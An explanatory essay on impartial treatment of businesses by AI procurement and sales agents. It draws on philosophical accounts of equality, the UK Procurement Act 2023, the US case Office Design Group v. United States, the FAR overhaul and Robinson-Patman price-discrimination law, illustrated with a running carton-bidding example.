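# Impartial treatment of businesses by AI agents that negotiate and allocate

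## Even-handedness in an agent that works for one side

Companies have begun to let AI systems buy for them. These systems collect bids, question suppliers, negotiate terms and sometimes close the deal. Suppose a furniture maker asks one to find a supplier for 20,000 cartons a month, and three suppliers reply. Dunmore offers cartons at 91 cents with delivery in twelve days, Hale at 92 cents in ten days, and Ostrow at 94 cents in seven days. The quality is the same, and the faster delivery is worth roughly its extra cost to the furniture maker. The bids are therefore comparable, but the system has to pick one. Hale's bid leaves unclear whether the price includes pallets. The system can ask, or it can assume they cost extra. It can also tell Ostrow that a rival has bid 91 cents and invite a lower price by Friday, without doing the same for Dunmore and Hale.

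An AI system that acts for someone in this way is an agent. The person or organisation it works for, here the furniture maker, is its principal, and the other businesses it deals with are its counterparties. The agent owes its principal loyalty, which here means getting it good cartons at a good price. Its obligations to Dunmore, Hale and Ostrow are much less clear. Nobody expects it to look after their profits. But if the agent clears up a question about pallets with Dunmore and Ostrow but never asks Hale, and Hale loses the contract as a result, Hale has a complaint that has nothing to do with race, sex or any other ground that discrimination law covers.

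### Partial to the principal, impartial among bidders

An agent that takes sides can still be impartial, because impartiality is always towards a particular group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, which says that A is impartial towards a group G in a respect R if and only if A's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of G gain or lose by them. For the cartons, A is the buying agent, G is the three bidders and R is the handling of their bids. The furniture maker is not a member of G, so the agent can push as hard as it likes for the furniture maker and still meet Gert's definition, as long as its handling of the bids is not influenced by whether Hale or Ostrow benefits.

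The encyclopedia gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may care for her children equally while preferring them to everyone else's, and she may also be impartial between the job candidates. The two practices differ because she should choose between candidates on merit, but merit should not affect how she cares for her children. A buying agent is like the committee. The merit of a bid is mostly its value to the principal, so the agent's loyalty to the principal sets the standard by which it ranks the bidders.

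The case is harder when the principal has a favourite. Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to stay with its current supplier, Hale, unless someone undercuts Hale by more than 2%. The agent is now partial to Hale in Gert's sense. Brad Hooker, another philosopher cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers to ask whether someone applies a rule impartially. On his account, a person fails to do so only when partiality guides them and conflicts with the distinctions that the rule makes decisive. An agent that keeps to the 2% threshold therefore applies the rule impartially, but one that quietly raises it to 3% because of its own leaning towards Hale does not. Hooker's account distinguishes the principal's preference from the agent's own, which Gert's definition does not.

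Even-handedness can still conflict with the principal's interest. A buyer that tells only one bidder the low price may get a better deal than one that tells everybody, and a second round for all three takes longer than a second round for one. In such cases, somebody has to decide how much the principal should give up to be fair. In other cases, fair treatment also serves the principal. Experimenters have found that the order of a list can sway AI agents, and an agent that picks Dunmore because it was listed first fails the furniture maker as well as Hale and Ostrow.

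### Where such agents are at work

A few very large firms already do this routinely. Pactum, whose chatbot automates contract negotiations, had Walmart as a customer by 2021 (Fortune, 2021). In an early Walmart pilot, according to a Harvard Business Review article quoted by the conference organiser ProcureCon Supply Chain, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 100 suppliers at the small end of Walmart's spending. The deals saved Walmart 1.5% on average and gave it another 35 days to pay, which means a small supplier waits that much longer for its money.

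Revilla and Saenz report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, they report, AI negotiates and a person approves the final agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, reports that thousands of Walmart suppliers are involved, citing Pactum. The trade outlet PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI at scale to negotiate binding terms.

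Beyond these examples, adoption is more limited. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology buyers for a 2026 study and found that most enterprises were piloting or using AI agents in procurement, but a clear majority kept a human in control. 71% said that trust in autonomous decisions was holding them back. Respondents also reported gains in speed more often than better deals. A survey of 240 procurement leaders, summarised by the software vendor Zycus in *Why Procurement AI is Stalling*, found that 82% were open to letting agents negotiate purchases but 6% had built agents that do so. Zycus sells procurement software and so benefits from reporting a gap between interest and use, but the low figure is consistent with BCG's findings. Pactum says its own reach is more than 50 large companies and $55 billion of spending.

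Consumers are getting buying agents too. Walmart will let customers' agents shop in its store, either with approval for each purchase or up to a spending limit, while Amazon blocks third-party agents, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). A leaning toward one detergent brand is trivial in an agent that buys for one household, but significant when millions of copies of the agent share it.

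### Like cases alike

The traditional principle for situations of this kind is to treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarian thought traces this principle to Plato's *Laws* and Aristotle's *Politics* and calls it the dominant view of equality up to Rousseau. Applying the principle to the carton bids raises four questions.

1. Who is the comparator, that is, the other business whose treatment serves as the yardstick?
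2. What counts as treating the two differently?
3. What justification, meaning a reason good enough to support the difference, is there?
4. How much difference matters? The cut-off is the materiality threshold, below which a difference in treatment, or in its effect, is too small to count as a breach.

Comparators need not be identical. To call two things equal is to say they match in one respect while differing in others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality. How closely they must match depends on the purpose. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, gives the example of two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance and one pound each on a grocer's scale, with neither instrument in error. Two bids can likewise be comparable for one decision and not for another. A bid at 99 cents is close enough to the rest that the agent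 should ask its bidder the same question about pallets, but perhaps too far off to deserve a second round.

Different treatment needs a more careful definition, because businesses can fare unequally in at least three ways. The process is unequal when one bidder gets information, time or a chance to revise that another does not. Terms are unequal when the agent offers or accepts different terms for different firms, such as splitting the order and paying Dunmore in 30 days and Hale in 90. Outcomes are unequal when one firm gets the contract and another does not. This is certain with one contract and three bidders, so an unequal outcome proves very little on its own.

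The three do not always match. A fair process may still leave Hale with worse terms because Hale bargained badly, and an unfair process may not change the result if the firm that had no chance to revise would have lost anyway. Which of them to examine depends partly on how agents behave. In the tests in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. If agents in the field behave similarly, counting closed deals will miss nearly all the unequal treatment between suppliers who each negotiate separately with the same buyer, because the differences will be in the terms.

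Whether a bias is material also depends on scale. A human buyer who slightly favours the suppliers he knows affects a few dozen firms, and the buyer at the next company probably favours others. An agent that negotiates with thousands of suppliers repeats the same slight bias each time. A difference too small to matter in a single purchase can then determine which firms stay in business, so the threshold for materiality has to account for the cumulative effect of many decisions as well as the effect of each one.

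### Why protected attributes do not settle it

The familiar tests for unfairness in automated decisions compare how people with a protected attribute fare against people without it. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law forbids using as a basis for decisions. These tests matter in procurement because companies have owners, but they can miss unfairness that has nothing to do with such attributes. For example, a small vendor may lose because it is fifth on the agent's list and the agent focuses on the top. The vendor belongs to no protected group, and another firm will be fifth next week. An auditor could compare awards to firms owned by women with awards to firms owned by men, find no gap, and never notice that the fifth bidder always loses.

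Discrimination law also specifies which reasons are forbidden, but someone still has to work out whether list position, a well-known brand or a prompt reply is a good reason to prefer one business over another. A prompt reply may well be a sign of a reliable supplier, while list position is irrelevant unless the list is a ranking.

### Westen's objection

Peter Westen, a legal scholar, argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982) that the old principle cannot help with that choice of reasons, because it has no content of its own. As Burton sets it out in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982), the argument is that "like" must mean alike in the respects that ought to count, because the other readings are absurd. No two people are alike in every respect, so on that reading the principle would apply to no one. If being alike in some respect were enough, everyone would have to get the same treatment,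 since any two people have something in common. Knowing which respects ought to count requires a standard that lays down who is due what, and anyone who has that standard can apply it case by case without the principle of equality.

Suppose the rule in the carton case is that every bidder who meets the requirements by Monday may revise its price. Hale and Ostrow both meet them, so both may revise. If the agent doesn't let Ostrow revise, it has broken the rule, and this is clear without comparing Ostrow with Hale. Westen concluded that equality is circular as a principle and confusing in practice, and that people should stop arguing in terms of it.

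Waldron's essay, a review of Westen's later book *Speaking of Equality* (1990), shows how much of this is right. A police force with a minimum height applies the same standard to men and women but turns away a larger share of the women. On Westen's view, the dispute should be about whether police officers need to be tall, because arguing about whether this is "really" equal treatment settles nothing. Similarly, an agent that reads only the first three bids on any list applies the same rule to every bidder. The rule is bad because a bid's place on the list has no bearing on the cartons, but "treat like cases alike" does not by itself show that. Equal treatment can also be wrong in itself, as when an agent lies to all three bidders.

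Several legal scholars answered Westen, including Chemerinsky (1983), who argued in *In Defense of Equality* that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky held that equality is still the one concept that makes different treatment matter. On this view, if the agent gave Ostrow a second round and Dunmore none, the difference needs explaining, even before anyone knows which explanations are good. Westen (1983) maintained his position in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, arguing that the emptiness lies in the meaning of the word itself. For someone instructing an agent, the two positions are closer than they seem, since both accept that the criteria must come from somewhere other than equality itself.

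Burton's own reply, which is more damaging and more useful, was that rules are empty in the same sense that equality is. The American constitution forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech, but the text does not settle whether that protects someone who hangs the governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether the act is more like a speech against the governor or more like an assault on him, so it falls back on comparing cases, which Westen's rules were supposed to make unnecessary. Buying agents will constantly face the same problem. Suppose the rule lets bidders clarify their bids after the deadline but not change them, and Hale then writes that its price of 92 cents never included pallets. An agent can only decide whether this is a clarification or a higher price by comparing Hale's message with others that are clearly one or the other, so it needs worked cases as well as rules.

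Peters (1997) agreed with Westen that the usual formula is a tautology, but identified a version that is not, in which treating one person a certain way is itself a reason to treat another in the same position that way. Suppose the deadline is Monday and the agent, on a whim, gives Hale until Wednesday. No rule entitled Hale to the extra two days, so if Ostrow now has a claim to them, it rests only on what Hale got. Westen could answer that there was a rule all along, that rivals for one contract share one deadline, and that this rule happens to require a comparison. That may be so, but the agent still cannot apply the rule to Ostrow without looking at how it treated Hale. Competitive bidding has many such rules, because a head start is an advantage only if others lack it.

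Waldron's reply is the deepest but the hardest to apply to commerce. He argued that equality, understood as equal concern for everyone, helps in choosing between criteria. In his example, a government with too few gas masks during missile attacks could give them first to citizens, to rescue workers or to the people most exposed. Those who go without can see how they benefit from masks for rescue workers, since they may need rescuing, and priority for the most exposed brings everyone nearer to the same level of safety. Putting citizens first offers nothing to the non-citizens left out. But this argument rests on the equal worth of human beings and on a state's duties to those it governs. A carton company is not a human being, and the furniture maker does not govern it. A weaker demand may still apply in commerce, that the agent decide for a reason it could give openly to the firm that lost.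 Telling the firm that its price was higher would meet this demand, but telling it that it was fifth would not.

### What a specification has to supply

If Westen is even partly right, a written instruction to "treat comparable vendors fairly" gives an agent almost nothing to act on and a tester nothing to check, because nearly any pattern of decisions treats vendors equally under some rule. A behavioural specification, a written statement of how an AI model should behave that is precise enough to train and test against, has to answer the four questions itself: which firms to compare, for which decisions, which reasons justify a difference, and how large a gap counts.

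The agent also has to fix its reasons for choosing before the bids come in. Waldron describes a party guest, the only redhead in the room, who announces that redheads should always get more cake. The rule is general, but he chose it because it favours him. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice after the fact, citing delivery time when the fast bidder wins and price when the cheap one does. This is much harder to do if the principal has set the criteria beforehand and given some indication of their weight.

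The agent will still sometimes not know whether two bidding firms are comparable. Some writers hold that it should then treat them equally by default. Westen denied that any such presumption follows from the formula, and Waldron agrees that it is at least not automatic. For example, a parent who is sure that three children wrecked the playroom, but unsure about the fourth, need not punish all four. For a buying agent, the answer probably depends on how much of a burden equal treatment would be. Putting the same question to all three carton makers takes seconds, so when in doubt the agent should ask them all. It can treat them equally in awarding the contract only by splitting the order or drawing lots, and the furniture maker may want neither.

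## Public buyers and their bidders: the UK Procurement Act and Office Design Group v. United States

Governments have had to answer these questions in writing because they spend public money and losing bidders can challenge how they spend it. The official who runs a public tender is in much the same position as the furniture maker's agent. In the United States, this official is the contracting officer, who must get the government good value while treating bidders impartially. Private companies are largely free of such duties, but the rules for public buyers show what impartiality among bidders can mean for someone who works for the buyer. The UK Procurement Act is most useful on justification, and Office Design Group v. United States is most useful on comparators and materiality.

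### The same treatment, unless a difference justifies otherwise

Section 12 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023* applies to public buyers from the first step towards a contract through to managing it after the award. Buyers must "have regard to" value for money, public benefit, openness about their decisions and integrity. The UK Government's *Guidance on Covered Procurement Objectives* explains that this means giving each objective genuine thought. The duty of equal treatment is stricter, because under section 12(2) buyers "must treat suppliers the same unless a difference between the suppliers justifies different treatment". If they treat suppliers differently, section 12(3) requires them to take all reasonable steps to avoid putting any supplier at an unfair advantage or disadvantage.

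Westen denied that "treat like cases alike" creates any presumption of equal treatment, but Parliament enacted one in the Procurement Act. A buyer needs a reason only when it treats suppliers differently, and the reason has to be a difference between them. Suppose a town council were buying the cartons and told only Ostrow that a rival had bid 91 cents, hoping for a lower price. The council's wish to save money would not justify this, because it does not distinguish Ostrow from Dunmore and Hale.

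Treating suppliers the same means giving them the same opportunity to compete, though their scores can still be very different. The UK Government says all suppliers should have the same information and deadlines, and compete under the same conditions and assessment criteria.

The government's examples show how the two steps fit together. In one, a supplier new to the market lacks a certificate that the contract requires. The buyer may let it stay in the competition if it has the certificate by the time of the award and the tender documents allow for this. Being new is a difference that justifies more time, but waiving the certificate would give the supplier an unfair advantage, presumably because the other bidders have already paid to get theirs. Westen might reply that the extra time is not different treatment, since any bidder without a certificate can use a concession printed in the tender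 documents. That may be right, but printing the concession also stops it from becoming a favour to one firm.

In another example, one bidder can only communicate remotely while the rest give their presentations in person. The buyer cannot avoid treating the remote bidder differently, so its obligations here come entirely from section 12(3). It has to give every bidder the same information and make sure that those who attend do not get informal access to its staff outside the presentations, such as a chat over coffee.

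The incumbent, the firm that already holds the contract, is a harder case because its advantage exists before the tender begins. The buyer cannot cut off its regular contact with the incumbent without disrupting the current contract. The government advises buyers to narrow the gap, for example by giving the other bidders as much information as possible, but says that an advantage gained by performing the contract does not automatically amount to unequal treatment. Suppose Hale already supplies the cartons. It knows that orders double in November, and the buyer can simply tell Dunmore and Ostrow. Hale is also cheaper because its machines are already set up for the right sizes, and nothing in the government's advice suggests that the buyer should cancel this out. It seems sensible for the buyer to share what the incumbent knows about it, without trying to offset the skills the incumbent has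 developed, which the buyer cannot share.

### Which differences justify what

The Act does not list the differences between suppliers that justify treating them differently. Lord True, the minister taking the bill through the House of Lords, discussed this in a letter headed *Procurement Bill* (2022), written to Lord Wallace of Saltaire, who had taken part in the committee debate on what was then clause 11 and is now section 12. Lord True conceded that the clause appeared to give buyers wide discretion, but argued that they had much less in practice. A justification has to be relevant to carrying out a procurement, given the aims of the legislation as a whole, and has to meet the ordinary standards of administrative law, such as reasonableness. In his view, better qualified staff and a better record on similar projects would clearly justify different treatment, but employing more or fewer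 people in a given area would not.

Unlike the quality of its staff, the number of local people a firm employs usually does not affect how well it will do the work. But the Procurement Act tells buyers to consider public benefit, and the UK Government allows them to give more weight to bids that contribute to social and economic development, if that factor is relevant to the contract and the buyer treats bidders equally. A council could therefore probably award marks for apprenticeships created under the contract, if it announced the criterion and scored every bid against it. It could not wait for the bids to arrive and then score the firm with the most local employees more leniently, because it would be choosing the rule to favour that firm.

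Lord True's example also conflates how bidders are scored with how they are treated during the competition, and an agent would need to keep these apart. A difference between bidders can justify one kind of treatment without justifying another. Better staff are a reason to give a bidder a higher mark, but not a later deadline. Ostrow's seven-day delivery may win it the contract, but it does not entitle Ostrow to a private hint about Dunmore's price. The government's guidance is easier to follow here because it treats scoring as applying the same criteria and weightings to every tender. On that view, a higher mark for a better team is a result of equal treatment and needs no exception from it.

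Under the guidance, suppliers may likewise offer different kinds of proof that they are financially sound, but the buyer has to judge every supplier's risk by the same standard. A firm founded three years ago cannot produce ten years of accounts, so an agent that insisted on them would exclude it for its age rather than its finances.

Different treatment can also make the competition equal. Lord True mentioned restrictions that stop a supplier with a conflict of interest from gaining an advantage over the others. Section 12(4) separately requires buyers to consider whether they can remove or reduce the barriers that small firms face. Most of the measures that the government suggests, such as avoiding short deadlines and giving losing bidders useful feedback, change the process for everyone. They help small firms most without treating large firms differently.

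### Thirty-three questions about furniture

Section 12 does not specify how alike two bids must be before treating them differently looks suspicious. *Office Design Group v. United States* (2020) is largely about this question. It was decided by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears disputes over federal contracts.

In May 2017 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) asked for proposals to supply furniture and related services to its healthcare facilities in five regions. It ranked technical capability above past performance, and past performance above price. It scored the technical proposals with a checklist of 33 yes-or-no questions. A bidder earned 2 points for each question it addressed sufficiently, and any bidder with fewer than 40 points (20 questions) was eliminated, whatever its price.

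Office Design Group bid in all five regions. The VA could find answers to only six of its questions in the company's proposal, which it gave 12 points. Nine other firms won contracts in each region, all with at least 40 points. Office Design Group protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also hears complaints about federal tenders, and then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. It lost both times and appealed.

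Office Design Group first argued that the VA had never announced that it would score proposals against the checklist. The Federal Circuit rejected this because the VA had told bidders in an amendment to the request that it would use the checklist to evaluate them. Office Design Group also argued that its proposal was similar enough to the winning ones that it should also have passed, and gave seven examples of unequal marking. The judges compared the proposals and found that Office Design Group had not covered the hardware and software it would use for drawings, or its staff's experience with infection control and patient privacy, as the winners had.

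The complaint was justified on two points, however. Neither Office Design Group nor A. Pomerantz, one of the winners, had described how it would inventory, catalogue and protect the VA's property, or which materials it would use to protect that property during installation. The VA gave Pomerantz 6 points as if it had supplied these descriptions, but gave Office Design Group none.

Office Design Group lost anyway. With the 6 points added, its score would have been 18.

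### How alike is alike enough

The Federal Circuit had not set a standard for claims of this kind, so it adopted the one already used by the Court of Federal Claims. The bidder must show that the buyer unreasonably marked it down for deficiencies that were "substantively indistinguishable" from, or nearly identical to, those in other proposals. If it cannot, the court should dismiss the claim. The same test applies when a buyer draws up a shortlist as when it awards the contract, which is sensible because a bidder left off the shortlist cannot win the contract.

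Two bids need only share a deficiency to be compared on it. The VA had given Office Design Group 12 points and Pomerantz at least 40, but the court still compared the parts of their proposals where both had left something out, and found the unequal marking that way. Similarly, Hale's and Ostrow's carton bids are comparable on pallets if both were unclear about pallets, even though their prices and delivery times differ.

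Other statements of the test can make this less clear. In *Koniag Management Solutions, Inc* (2025), GAO described the comparator as another proposal that was substantively indistinguishable. Hardly any bidder could find one if that meant the whole document, but in practice GAO looked at the part in dispute. The State Department had bought software support from ASRC for about $150 million, although Koniag had offered it for about $118 million. Both had the same overall technical rating, but ASRC had the better rating for past performance, and Koniag complained that the evaluators had judged its record more harshly. Two of ASRC's earlier contracts covered all 12 task areas and were similar in value to the new one, while none of Koniag's covered all 12. GAO denied the protest because the ratings reflected that difference. The State Department had told bidders in its request for quotations that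 the size and scope of earlier work would count, so this was a fair reason to treat the two records differently.

A bidder can also win by showing that the buyer was inconsistent in applying objective requirements, such as page limits, formatting rules or submission deadlines. It does not have to show that the proposals were alike in substance. If the limit is 50 pages, and the buyer reads all 60 pages of one proposal but stops at page 50 of another, it does not matter that one firm makes desks and the other makes beds. The Federal Circuit did not explain the distinction at length, but the reason is fairly clear. Counting pages takes no expertise, so a court that checks the count does not interfere with the buyer's judgment.

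### Unequal treatment without a remedy

A bidder that proves unequal treatment gets no remedy unless it also proves prejudice, which means showing that it would have had a substantial chance of a contract without the buyer's error. Whether it meets this materiality threshold depends on its position as well as the size of the error. Six more points could not help a firm with 12, but they would have brought a firm with 34 to the pass mark. That firm would still have had to compete on past performance and price, but it would have had a serious claim.

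Office Design Group's outcome is the same whichever way the error is corrected. Marking both firms down leaves it at 12, and marking both up raises it to 18. But marking both down could have changed Pomerantz's result. If its total was 44 or less, it passed only because it received points for descriptions it never wrote. The court did not give Pomerantz's total and did not need to, because it was deciding whether Office Design Group had lost a real chance.

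This makes sense as a rule about remedies, because rerunning a tender in five regions for a firm that would fail again wastes everyone's time. But it would be a poor rule for judging how an agent behaves. An agent that gives one firm credit for a missing answer and refuses it to another has a fault, whether or not that changed the result this time. If it marks thousands of bids the same way, some will have a score, such as 34, at which the fault does change the result.

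### What so strict a test lets through

One objection to this test is that real proposals almost never contain identical answers, so a buyer that wants to favour someone can nearly always point to a difference. Suppose two firms describe how they will train installers, one in five sentences and the other in four, and the buyer gives the first the maximum 2 points and the second none. If a court decides that the answers were not nearly identical, the claim fails, and the court never considers whether one extra sentence justified a 2-point difference.

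Most of Office Design Group's examples only weakly support this objection, because the firm had left out things that the winners had included. The staffing plan is a better example, because the firm did submit one. The lower court found that it had little on the staff's healthcare qualifications and that the winners' plans were "more responsive and descriptive". The test is least helpful with differences of degree like this one.

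The Federal Circuit defended the threshold by arguing that without it, courts could second-guess technical ratings that the law leaves to the buyer's discretion. This argument has considerable merit, since the VA knows more about hospital furniture than the judges do, and any losing bidder can find a passage in a winning proposal that resembles one of its own. A bidder can also challenge a decision without comparing proposals, by arguing that it had no rational basis or that the buyer broke a regulation. The firm that wrote four sensible sentences and got nothing might do better with the first of these arguments, although the court would still give the buyer considerable latitude.

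The objection is correct that the test catches only blatant cases, but the test determines only when a court will step in. The contracting officer's duty to be impartial is wider, and an official who adjusts the marks slightly to help a favourite breaches it even if no court could ever tell.

The court's reason for limiting its review also applies much less to someone checking an AI agent. Judges see one decision and a paper record, and they cannot have the VA score the same proposals again with the names swapped. A tester can have an agent do this, and can also write the two bids to be indistinguishable from the start.

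The British wording in section 12(2) puts the burden on the buyer to show a difference that justifies what it did, whereas the American test makes the losing bidder show that there was no difference of substance. A British council that gave 2 points for five sentences and none for four would have to explain what the fifth sentence added. How much this helps a losing bidder depends on how closely the courts examine the explanation. Lord True expected them to apply the normal standard of reasonableness.

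### The sentence that dropped out of the American rules

In *Office Design Group*, the court relied partly on a sentence in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, to explain why a buyer may give dissimilar proposals different ratings. The sentence provided that contractors "shall be treated fairly and impartially but need not be treated the same". GAO quoted it for the same purpose in the Koniag decision.

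In April 2025 an executive order called for a much shorter FAR, limited to what statute or sound procurement requires. A marked-up comparison published by the law firm Crowell shows that the resulting model text for part 1 of the FAR removed the sentence, along with the whole set of performance standards it belonged to. The government's *FAR Overhaul* page dates the first version of that text to 2 May 2025.

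Nothing directly replaced the sentence. The model text's short list of guiding principles includes promoting "competition and fair opportunity" and conducting business with "integrity, fairness, and openness". The second principle was already in the old rules, but the words "fair opportunity" are new. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the proposed rule that would make the changes to part 1 permanent, slightly weakens the second principle, so that the purchasing system would "promote conducting business" in this way. The principles leave open whether treating businesses fairly means treating them the same.

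The model text and the proposed rule both keep the contracting officer's separate duty. The old rule required contracting officers to ensure that contractors "receive impartial, fair, and equitable treatment". The new texts use the same words but extend them to "offerors and contractors", an offeror being a firm that has submitted a bid. This makes explicit what the Federal Circuit had already inferred from the old wording, that the duty covers the evaluation of every proposal and not just dealings with the winning firm.

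A losing bidder is unlikely to succeed in arguing that, because the permission to treat contractors differently is gone, buyers must now treat them all identically. The FAR Council states that it wants to reinforce contracting officers' discretion, and the proposed text gives them "wide latitude to exercise business judgment". Government Executive's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* reports that many of the changes turn requirements into options. The council's summary of its changes to part 1 does not mention the deleted sentence, and it would probably have done so if the deletion were meant to overturn how federal buyers compare bids. The "substantively indistinguishable" test also came from earlier court decisions and from respect for the buyer's discretion, neither of which depends on the missing words. The next court to face the question will probably have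 to infer from the word "impartial" the permission that the regulation used to state.

Part 1 currently exists in two versions. The official text, *Federal Acquisition Regulations System* (2026), still contained the sentence in the edition that took effect on 13 March 2026. But federal agencies can depart from the FAR through deviations, and virtually all have adopted the model text this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The VA, the buyer in *Office Design Group*, is on the government's list of agencies with deviations for part 1.

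The FAR Council published its proposed rule for part 1 on 23 June 2026 and allowed 30 days for comments. At the time, it planned two further packages to cover the rest of the FAR, according to OMB (2026), the White House budget office. It published the second package on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October. As of 25 September, Wiley counted eight of the 12 planned rules as proposed, and the council had given no date for finalizing any rule in the second package.

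## Sellers and competing buyers: the Robinson-Patman Act and the eye-drop case

Agents also work for sellers. Suppose an agent for Hale, the carton maker, charges a chain of packaging shops 80 cents a carton and an independent shop on the same street 88 cents. The rules for public buyers do not bind Hale, and American law mostly lets private sellers set their own prices. But the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 can make such a price gap unlawful, because the two shops compete for the same customers.

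Congress passed the Act during the Great Depression, when large grocery chains were using their purchasing power to demand special prices from suppliers and seemed likely to drive independent shops out of business. A shop can complain under the Act regardless of who owns it. The government rarely enforces the Act, but private firms still sue, and a recent suit over eye drops raises most of the questions that an agent selling to competing firms would face. Judge Mendoza (2026) wrote the opinion in that case, *LA International Corp. v. Prestige Brands Holdings, Inc.*, for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

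### Which customers are comparable

Section 2(a) of the Act applies when a seller charges two purchasers different prices for goods "of like grade and quality" and the difference may harm competition. In the Ninth Circuit, a customer that paid more can show that it competes with the favoured customer by proving that the two have outlets near each other, bought goods of the same grade and quality from the seller at about the same time, and operate at the same level of trade, for example as wholesalers.

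Hale's two shops pass this test easily if they bought the same carton in the same month. A packaging shop 300 miles away would probably fail it, and so would a wholesaler that supplies shops but does not run one.

The test does not mention size, so the chain may buy a hundred times as many cartons as the independent and still be its comparator. Size matters only later, as a possible justification, and then Hale has to show how much money the larger orders saved it. If size made two customers incomparable, no small shop could ever complain about a chain's price, and the Act was meant to allow such complaints. Anyone writing rules for an agent also has to decide whether each feature of a business belongs in the definition of "comparable" or on the list of possible justifications. Once a feature is in the definition, nobody has to defend its use case by case, as they would if it were a justification.

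The Act also requires a price difference between purchasers, and courts generally require two completed sales. A shop that refuses Hale's price of 88 cents is not a purchaser, so the agent's worst quotes may fall outside the Act.

### Seventy-two cents and a coupon

Prestige Consumer Healthcare makes Clear Eyes, a brand of eye drops for redness. It sells them to wholesalers that supply convenience stores, petrol stations and liquor stores, and to the membership warehouse chains Costco and Sam's Club. In 2016 the wholesalers paid $14.76 for a box of twelve bottles and Costco paid $14.04, about 5% less. Two to four times a year, Prestige also offered Costco's customers a $3.00 coupon, redeemed at the till.

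Costco put the boxes on sale at $14.99, so its customers paid $11.99 with the coupon. A wholesaler matching that price would have lost $2.77 a box. Wholesalers could buy the drops for less at Costco than from the manufacturer, and at least four of the ten in the case testified that they had switched to buying from Costco.

Prestige argued that the coupon should not count, because the $3.00 went to shoppers and Costco's own price was still $14.04. The court counted it, which put Costco's net price at $11.04 a box, $3.72 (25%) below the wholesalers' price. The judges reasoned that the wholesalers lost business precisely because shoppers got the benefit. This seems right, and it makes comparing invoices a risky way to audit a selling agent, since here the invoices would have shown only 72 cents of the $3.72 gap.

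The jury found for the wholesalers and awarded damages to nine of them. Prestige had also charged the tenth, Border Cash & Carry, more than it charged Costco, but Border recovered nothing because the jury decided that it was too far from any Costco to compete with one. The same pricing was therefore unlawful only towards the wholesalers that competed with Costco.

That result makes sense for a statute about competition, where the wrong is one firm losing business to another. It fits less well with the idea that a firm should get a reason for its treatment. If Hale's agent charges a remote shop 8 cents more per carton on a whim, the shop loses that money even if no nearby rival profits from it.

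### Reasons for charging less

A seller can still charge competing customers different prices if it has an accepted reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, lists three: actual differences in cost, changed conditions, and a good-faith effort to meet a competitor's equally low price. Courts also allow a price difference that pays the buyer for services it performs.

The cost defence covers savings in making, selling or delivering the goods that come from the quantities a customer buys or the way the seller supplies that customer. The price difference must make "only due allowance" for those savings. Suppose Hale saves 5 cents a carton by sending the chain full lorries instead of dropping off small bundles. That saving justifies only 5 cents of the 8-cent difference. Prestige argued that its lower price to Costco reflected differences in packaging and delivery, but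 still lost.

In FTC v. Morton Salt (1948), the Supreme Court held that buying in larger quantities does not by itself justify a lower price. Morton charged $1.60 a case for small orders of table salt and $1.35 to any customer that bought 50,000 cases in a year. The offer was open to everyone, but only five companies, all large grocery chains, had ever bought enough to get the lowest price. The Court treated this as discrimination because almost no shop could use the discount in practice. An agent that applies one price list to all its customers may therefore still discriminate between them if only a few firms can reach the discount thresholds and cost savings do not explain the price differences.

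Changed conditions mostly involve timing. Hale can sell cartons printed for Christmas at half price in January, even though a shop that bought in November paid full price. Sellers can also discount goods that are about to spoil.

The most useful defence for an agent that negotiates is meeting competition. If Dunmore offers cartons to the chain at 80 cents, Hale's agent may match that price for the chain and keep charging the independent 88. The defence doesn't cover knowingly beating a rival's price, so the agent could not knowingly go down to 78 and rely on it. To act in good faith, the agent also needs some reason to believe that Dunmore's offer exists. It could ask the chain for a copy of the quote, or check whether the figure is plausible given what Dunmore charges elsewhere. It should not ask Dunmore, because competitors who check prices with each other risk breaking the law against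 price-fixing.

A functional discount pays a customer for its work in distributing the product. In Texaco v. Hasbrouck (1990), the Supreme Court required that the buyer actually do the work and bear its costs, and that the discount have some relation to those costs or to the seller's savings. Each quarter, Prestige paid Costco 3.95% of what Costco spent on Clear Eyes, in return for advertising and promotion. It offered the wholesalers nothing similar. Under section 2(d) of the Act, a seller that pays one customer for such services must make payments available on proportionally equal terms to all the customers competing with it. The trial judge found that Prestige had also broken this rule, again except towards Border Cash & Carry.

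So a payment for real work can still be unfair if only one customer had the chance to do it. A selling agent could easily make this mistake because it would negotiate the promotion with Costco in one conversation and the price with a wholesaler in another, and neither would look odd on its own.

Bargaining skill is not an accepted reason for a price difference. Hale's agent has a defence if a chain produces Dunmore's quote, but not if the chain merely argues longer or has a better agent. This rule is severe for a machine whose job is to get the best price each customer will accept, because if it succeeds, its prices will differ partly according to how well each customer negotiates.

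### How much harm is enough

Unequal prices without a good reason violate section 2(a) only if they may harm competition. The Supreme Court has accepted two ways for the disfavoured firm to prove this. It can show that sales or profits moved to the favoured firm, or that the favoured firm received a significant price reduction over a substantial period. The second method follows from Morton Salt, which allows a court to infer harm from the circumstances without proof of each lost customer.

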